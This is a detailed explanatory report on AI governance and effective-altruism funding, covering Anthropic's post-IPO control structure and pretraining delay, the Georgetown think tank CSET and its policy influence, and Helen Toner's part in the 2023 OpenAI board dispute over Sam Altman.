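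The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares to institutional buyers in 2024. The first batch, about two-thirds of the shares, sold for $884 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives that figure as the proceeds, and it often appears as the total, but the estate sold the rest a few months later for about $452 million. The two sales raised roughly $1.3 billion, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

The money went toward repaying FTX's creditors. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, but it was worth more than 80 times that when it went public. The sale also transferred a large block of shares from effective altruists to ordinary financial investors, who had no particular reason to want Anthropic to go slowly. How much that matters depends on what shareholders can make the company do.

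### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders have little power to compel Anthropic to act. The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. That purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

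This legally protects directors who turn down profitable work. It does not require them to turn any down, because Delaware law largely lets them decide how to weigh profit against other interests, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over those decisions. A member of the public who thought Anthropic had endangered humanity could not. Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors, which Anthropic determines through five classes of stock.

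| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
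| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be the independent part of this design. Its trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) listed four trustees and one empty seat in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization and was previously a managing director of GiveWell. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

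Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. A former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at standing up to a powerful chief executive, but he will depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell him when he needs to.

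The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is to choose directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out who had chosen each director as of early October, before the new share classes existed. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, a majority, but had filled only three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The fourth had been empty since May. The remaining directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. As chief executive, Dario Amodei broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so on a board of six he could win a vote with the support of only his sister and Razavi.

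The co-founders control Anthropic through the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company issues. Anthropic told prospective investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Public investors gain real influence only if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote, in which case the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The share lapses once the number of co-founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

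Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Together they own around a tenth of Anthropic. They will not lose control by giving the shares away, because Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give up 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements among the filing's attachments that irrevocably give Amodei the votes of shares belonging to two charities. Those extra votes will rarely matter while the founders are united, but they would in a deadlock.

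### Who can overrule whom

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, they might be able to stop him. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain major steps, and loops presumes this is so that the trust's directors can block them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, also says the trust can stop company decisions, though it calls the trust opaque. If the trust's directors would not act, the trust could replace them, and a new majority could dismiss the chief executive.

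The founders can overrule the trust if they vote together with the employees, according to Mowshowitz. The trust can therefore win a dispute if Amodei stands alone or the staff side with the trust, but it would probably lose to a united company. OpenAI's directors saw in 2023 how much a chief executive gains when employees rally to him, and Anthropic's rules give employees a formal say. Rijo reports that employees lose their shares if they go to work for a competitor, so someone who resigned in protest and joined a rival would also lose their vote.

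The trust gains power when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could then replace only some of the directors in any one year. The trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the Class F share lapses. The trust is therefore least independent now, while the founders are making the decisions that worry people most.

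Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela, is both Anthropic's president and the chair of the board that supervises him. The board also approves changes to the safety policy that her husband works on. Stock exchange rules normally require an independent committee to nominate directors. The trust was designed to keep Anthropic independent of its owners, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from that rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent of the family, since its only members are Narasimhan and Liddell.

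Few of these protections exist at an ordinary technology company, where the founders often hold the controlling votes and no trust picks any directors. Anthropic has accepted some limits that such companies don't, but it still leaves a great deal to the good faith of seven people, given the stakes Amodei himself describes.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how Anthropic does good the "Race to the Top". In his account, when a company adopts a responsible practice, people who care about that practice want to work there. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few such refusals, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. Published safety research also spreads directly, because competitors can use it.

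Amodei acknowledges that although the leading company has the most influence on the others, getting into the lead pushes everyone to move faster. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite mistakes, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The mechanism is believable and has probably worked in some cases. Other companies did copy the first Responsible Scaling Policy, but they could copy the weaker version 3 just as easily. Amodei also makes a larger claim, that AI is less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic. His anecdotes about recruits cannot establish this, because they don't show what would have happened if some of the field's best researchers had not built a third leading laboratory. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its first, sets out goals such as making safety "a universal practice backstopped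 by law" and assesses progress toward them. It is a useful record of what Anthropic is trying to do, but Anthropic wrote both the goals and most of the assessment.

Moskovitz, who helped pay for the experiment, has become one of its critics. He told The New York Times on the day of the stock market debut that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The strategy depends on that claim. A careful leader is valuable if careful work is enough to make advanced AI safe, but mainly shortens the time left to find out how if nobody yet knows.

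### The six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the company raised $81 billion at $83 a share. It was the largest stock offering in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the stock opened 34% above the offering price.

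Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

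The delay is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than any essay, because it took time and skilled labor from Anthropic while its new shareholders were watching. It also shows the founders' control working as intended, since investors who disliked the delay could not reverse it. No outsider could have ordered it either, and none can make Anthropic extend it if the work is unfinished in January.

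The six-week delay went further than investors had reason to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is a modest exception to that position, and Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that powerful AI can be made safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be.

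He now wants laws to achieve some of what the race to the top was supposed to achieve. In September he called for outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees, for governments and companies to manage the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he outlined legislation that would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

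That last proposal appears to conflict with what Anthropic told investors. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, handing AI development over to AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The two positions can be reconciled, because a speed limit that binds every company would not make any of them fall behind. But Amodei is then asking governments for a restraint that he does not think his own company could adopt alone without falling behind.

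## Helen Toner and the Georgetown think tank CSET

The laws Amodei wants would need lawmakers and officials who understand AI. Open Philanthropy began funding such expertise for Washington in January 2019, when it gave $55 million to a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Helen Toner, who had managed Open Philanthropy's grant process, joined the founding staff and now directs the center.

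### From grantmaking to Beijing and Georgetown

Toner studied chemical engineering at the University of Melbourne. At Open Philanthropy she became a senior research analyst and advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy. According to FAS's short biography, *Helen Toner*, she then spent nine months in Beijing studying China's AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (now GovAI). She started at CSET as director of strategy and plans. By June 2019 she was testifying on Chinese technology before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

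She later ran CSET's Foundational Research Grants, which pays technical researchers to work on questions that matter for policy. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the example of OpenMined, a nonprofit that arranged for Anthropic and the British government to test software that lets outsiders examine a company's private model without exposing its secrets. Toner was giving out grants again, most likely with money from Open Philanthropy. She and Jacob Steinhardt, a former Open Philanthropy adviser, also co-wrote a 2020 article warning against using machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 while working at CSET, and a CSET paper she co-wrote in October 2023 added to her conflict with Altman.

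### A bet on Jason Matheny

According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Luke Muehlhauser investigated the first grant. The case for it rested largely on Jason Matheny, the founding director. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services, and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with people in defense, intelligence and policymaking. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, since he had worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on meat grown from cells. It thought nobody else combined these interests with such strong national security credentials.

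Most of Jason Matheny's senior colleagues at CSET came from government and universities. Open Philanthropy named seven of them and had employed only Toner. William Hannas had followed Chinese technology for the CIA, Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

Open Philanthropy thought national security officials cared too much about keeping a technological lead. A lead does not prevent accidents, and the race to get one can cause accidents or tempt a country to strike first. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig had made this case in *Technology Roulette*, a report Open Philanthropy had paid to publicize. Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would give officials advice that took such dangers seriously.

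Open Philanthropy also listed the grant's risks, including that perhaps nobody yet knew enough about advanced AI to give useful advice. CSET might also attract regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

Matheny left, and by March 2021 he was working in the Biden White House. Murdick succeeded him at CSET. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended its second-largest grant to CSET, with Muehlhauser again as investigator.

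| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | To launch the center, over five years |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |

The three grants add up to $101.9 million. Press reports often give $97 million because reporters added the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021 to the first grant. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the later money validated CSET's work. He expected the money to last through 2025.

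### Who pays for CSET now

In the annual report for its fifth year, CSET (2023) listed Open Philanthropy as its only donor above $100 million. The next band, from $1 million to $6 million, had three donors. Even if every other listed donor had given the most its band allowed, Open Philanthropy would have supplied more than four-fifths of the money. Murdick wrote that CSET would diversify its funding in 2024.

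CSET has made some progress toward relying less on Open Philanthropy. CSET (2026) listed its 2025 donors, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving was among them. The largest donors were Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and an individual named Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. CSET could still have been spending Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant, but the list suggests that Open Philanthropy was no longer renewing its support at the old scale. CSET also seems to have shrunk, from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to about 50 in 2025.

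Toner took over in the middle of this change, becoming CSET's interim executive director on September 2, 2025, when Murdick left. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* listed her as executive director by August. Her main problem as director may be replacing the kind of grant that made CSET possible. Murdick had praised that grant because it let researchers choose important topics without having to produce something for a sponsor every few months. A center with one generous funder has more day-to-day freedom than one that relies on small contracts, but it also has more to lose if that funder is displeased.

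New donors also bring new conflicts of interest. Google develops frontier models, and CSET writes about how to govern them. Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET studies, though it gave less than $15,000 in 2025. CSET's *Funding Policy* requires employees to disclose outside interests, and CSET regularly reviews those disclosures and can take someone off a project. For donors, CSET relies on publishing their names and accepting only those who respect its independence. It sets no limit on how much of its budget one donor may provide.

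### Research that reached policymakers

CSET looks for facts that officials cannot easily get elsewhere, often from Chinese-language sources. It had translated 510 documents by the end of 2023, and its staff gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times that year.

CSET's best-known work is on computer chips. In 2020 it published a paper on why advanced chips matter for AI, and its researchers then mapped the supply chain that produces them. They found that the United States and its allies could limit China's access to the equipment needed to make them. CSET says this research, and the contacts with officials that came with it, helped prepare the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave billions of dollars to American chipmaking. CSET also believes its work informed more than one administration's thinking on equipment exports.

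The Biden administration went further on October 7, 2022, by restricting exports of the advanced chips themselves. CSET does not claim credit for that decision. It says it then turned to a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet from data centers elsewhere.

In a February 2023 report, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for better data on these investments. Congress and the White House were then debating whether to restrict them. President Biden later signed an executive order on outbound investment that, by CSET's account, reflected some of the policies in the report.

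Toner helped write a 2023 study that used procurement records to compare what the American and Chinese militaries were buying. CSET extended the method in September 2025, when it examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defense contracts and found that newer commercial vendors were winning them alongside traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal first reported the findings. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, spoke at a conference based partly on the report, and CSET says the findings informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

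Nearly all of this evidence comes from CSET, which has to persuade donors that it matters. A report can appear before a policy without having caused it, and many other people were urging restrictions on China. When CSET announced its funding increase, it listed government bodies that had cited its research, including the White House and the National Security Commission on AI. These citations show that officials read the work, though Matheny was a member of the commission. The most independent evidence may come from China's government. According to the Wikipedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Chinese officials announced in May 2023 that they would cut some foreign access to public records because of studies by think tanks like CSET.

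The same article reports a threat to CSET's independence unrelated to its funders. Anna Puglisi, a former CSET researcher, told a congressional committee in September 2024 that the Chinese genetics company BGI had threatened to sue her for libel over a report she wrote there. Georgetown had at first refused to cover her legal costs.

CSET probably had real influence, but it only partly matched what Open Philanthropy said it was paying for. Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to think less about superiority and more about accidents and arms races. CSET has published on accidents, including a series by Toner and colleagues on AI safety. Yet the work with the clearest route into policy helped the United States stay ahead of China, and CSET called its 2025 spring symposium *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. This could be read as proof that the researchers followed their own judgment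 rather than their funder's, or it may be that policymakers adopted ideas they already favored. Under Toner, CSET plans to work more on the security risks of frontier AI, and in the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research.

### From CSET to the White House and RAND

CSET has also influenced policy through the people who left it. By August 2021, former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and others had gone to Stanford. CSET's list of their destinations included no AI companies, but it is more than five years old.

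The most important move after Matheny's was by Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor on CSET's founding team who led its work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny brought him to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The news site Semafor later called him one of the key architects of the restrictions on chip exports to China.

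Buchanan, a CSET scholar hired by CSET's first director, helped write the kind of policy that CSET had studied. This is stronger evidence of CSET's influence than any citation, but weaker evidence that Buchanan was serving Moskovitz's financial interests. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the chip controls. But CSET was writing about chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and taxpayers paid Buchanan's salary while he was in government. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

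Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became chief executive of RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy later gave a further $2.5 million and $6 million. Matheny could decide how to spend all $34.5 million. Open Philanthropy said it made one of the gifts partly because it thought well of his work at CSET and in the White House.

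RAND soon had influence of its own. VentureBeat recounted a December 2023 Politico report that RAND researchers had been central to the requirements in Biden's executive order on AI. Matheny had told colleagues in October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week. In September 2023 he had also become one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though he was no longer a trustee by October 2026. For a time, he led a major government adviser on AI while helping to oversee an AI company and spending money from a funder with ties to that company. RAND said it had reviewed the trusteeship for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in Anthropic.

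Two other CSET alumni went on to lead the Horizon Institute for Public Service, including Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and executive director. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy provided its initial funding, about $2.9 million, in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

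### Press criticism and the replies

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was mainly about Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a license to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

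Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley quoted in the article, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, also quoted, objected to the arrangement itself because he thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest.

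Zwetsloot answered that Horizon had no policy goals, did not select fellows for their views on AI risk, and did not steer them to particular offices. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. The document qualifies Zwetsloot's answer but does not refute it. The Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

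Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money was behind its interest in regulation. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare startups with less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine was right that a startup with a small model would escape such rules, but Raji had in mind a startup trying to catch up with Anthropic, which would not escape them. However, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which does not fit the theory that the network was pushing for licensing on Anthropic's behalf.

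Speaking for CSET, Tessa Baker conceded that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor but said the center had full discretion over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers stressed the harms AI was already doing. Its publications support her. In July 2023 Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of CSET had proposed a system for recording and classifying such harms, and much of the center's other work concerned China, chips and the technical workforce. Raji's criticism therefore applies less to CSET than to the organizations that focused on extinction. Stretton's applies better, because one donor had paid for almost all of CSET's work, whatever the topic.

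Fortune (2023) went further than Politico, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The description is unfair to the grants, because Open Philanthropy published them and their amounts on its website. It better fits an episode at RAND that Politico uncovered. In April 2023 the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said Alstott had wanted it kept private because it was not yet final.

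More recent criticism has come from the right. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders, and named Moskovitz. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge against groups that warn about AI. By then the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading "doom", as *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported. The academic critics of 2023 had wanted more regulation of AI systems already in use and thought Open Philanthropy's grantees were getting in the way. The administration complains instead that they frighten people, and its critics reply that it is trying to distract from the public's growing worry about AI.

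## Helen Toner on OpenAI's board

Toner joined the board that controlled OpenAI in September 2021, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him and Toner agreed to step down as a director.

### Karnofsky's successor

Karnofsky recommended Toner when he gave up the board seat that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had created. The grant had run out by then, and the existing directors had the power to choose his successor. OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment on September 8 and mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy but not Karnofsky. Altman said he was "delighted", and Greg Brockman, then chairman, said he valued her thinking about long-term risks. The announcement also included praise for a paper she had co-written for CSET on testing AI models and sharing information about accidents.

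OpenAI's parent was a charity, so its directors did not answer to shareholders. American law requires a charity's directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests and anyone else's (the duty of loyalty). OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its for-profit company had to put that mission before profit, and it warned investors that it might be wise to treat their money as a donation. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and a majority of directors could remove any other director. OpenAI's rules also called for most directors to be independent, meaning they owned no equity in the business.

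Toner was one of nine directors at first. Three of the others left in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them. They were Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded a competing AI company; Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president.

| Director in November 2023 | Position | Ties to effective altruism or its main funders | Part in the dismissal |
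|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None of note | Dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | None of note | Lost his board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None of note | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur, also at RAND | Trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many of the movement's projects | Voted for it |
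| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Former Open Philanthropy employee; CSET depended on its grants | Voted for it |

Altman and Brockman were never going to vote against Altman, so removing him took all four of the others.

### A year of disputes

Much of the sworn evidence about this period exists because Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. Lawyers questioned the main participants in 2025, and the court unsealed parts of their depositions in January 2026. Jurors watched some of the testimony on video that May.

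Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis told the jury that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis has four children with Musk and is not a neutral witness, but she had no stake in defending Toner. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, responded to this complaint in The Economist in 2024, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That makes OpenAI's silence easier to understand, but it was a poor way to treat a board responsible for how OpenAI released its technology.

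The next dispute was over D'Angelo's seat. In excerpts published by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Toner said the directors had agreed on a conflict-of-interest rule that excluded anyone closely involved with a company training advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. Quora's product Poe gave users access to models from OpenAI and its competitors, but Quora trained none of its own. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing people inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman to try to sort this out with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had never tried, and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove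 a director who had become more active since the board saw GPT-4 demonstrated in summer 2022.

D'Angelo also asked the board whether OpenAI's startup fund was fair to OpenAI's own investors, a question he had heard at a dinner. In the emails that followed, the directors discovered that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that Altman had not told them, even though he was counted as an independent director. OpenAI has since said that the ownership was temporary and that Altman did not profit from it. Altman also suggested making a personal campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd, whom he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it would be very inappropriate.

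The board's dispute over new directors bears most on the Open Philanthropy circle. The board considered four specialists in AI safety: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. All but Hendrycks had worked for or advised Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman stalled, mostly proposed people with startup experience instead, and contributed significantly to a deadlock. He may have been trying to avoid oversight, as she suspected, but he also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because another director from that circle would have changed the balance of a six-person board. Christiano also became one of Anthropic's trustees that year, which would have been hard to reconcile with the board's rule on conflicts.

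### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it did not follow through. For example, a government can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or a company can spend money in advance that it cannot get back.

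In a few pages on AI companies, Toner and her co-authors discussed the "system card" that OpenAI had published with GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks and the work done to reduce them, as an attempt to signal caution. But they argued that ChatGPT had drowned out the signal, because its release a few months earlier had pushed competitors to hurry out their own products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The paper presented this as a credible sign of restraint and a way of avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

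Altman complained to Toner that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and he told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever recalled thinking that publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He also testified that he had supported removing her, at least at one point.

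Their objection was reasonable, because a director had publicly compared her company unfavorably with a competitor in which her employer's largest donors had money. The objection is weaker at a charity than at an ordinary company, because Toner owed her loyalty to OpenAI's mission, and a paper about whether companies were cutting corners was relevant to that mission. She could still have warned the other directors before the paper appeared, or left that case study to her co-authors.

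Altman's next move hurt him more than the paper hurt OpenAI. McCauley testified that he falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. The lie, if it was one, mattered because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three votes, and McCauley's would have been the fourth they needed. In March 2024 Altman apologized, without naming Toner, for not handling his dispute with a former director with more grace and care, but he did not concede that he had lied.

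Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that Altman began lying to other directors about her in late October, when they were already talking seriously about dismissing him. If so, the quarrel over the paper confirmed a distrust the directors already felt.

### The memo and the vote

Toner and Sutskever agree that he helped start the process that led to Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not been feasible until board departures in 2023 left a majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman.

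After Sutskever talked with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, they asked him for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email and recommended firing Altman. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

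McCauley confirmed six matters that had influenced the board. Three were the failed search for a safety director, what Altman had said about her and Toner, and the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the directors. The other three concerned a safety board, run jointly with Microsoft, that was supposed to review new models. Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which McCauley called a misrepresentation. He had failed to disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the safety board's review. He had also said, falsely in McCauley's view, that the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo.

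Murati has since supported the last charge under oath. She testified that she did not believe Altman had told her the truth about what the lawyers had said (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her as worrying that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider.

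The four directors voted to fire Altman on November 16, and Sutskever told him on a video call the next day. Fan and Nguyen, in a Harvard law journal, quote the board's public explanation that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from OpenAI within hours. They gave Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, only minutes of warning and published no examples of Altman's conduct.

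### Five days in November

The board made Murati interim chief executive and expected her to steady the company. In a meeting that weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered her putting it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

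A month later, she told The Wall Street Journal that her remark was a reply to a company lawyer, who had argued that the directors would be breaking their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She said she had meant that their duty was to the mission. She had a good legal case, but the remark was a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and they repeated it widely.

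By then Murati was losing confidence in the board. She testified that it had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Field found in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she had at first privately backed Altman's dismissal while also talking to him about his return. Late on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, with Murati's name first, then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever testified that he signed too because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

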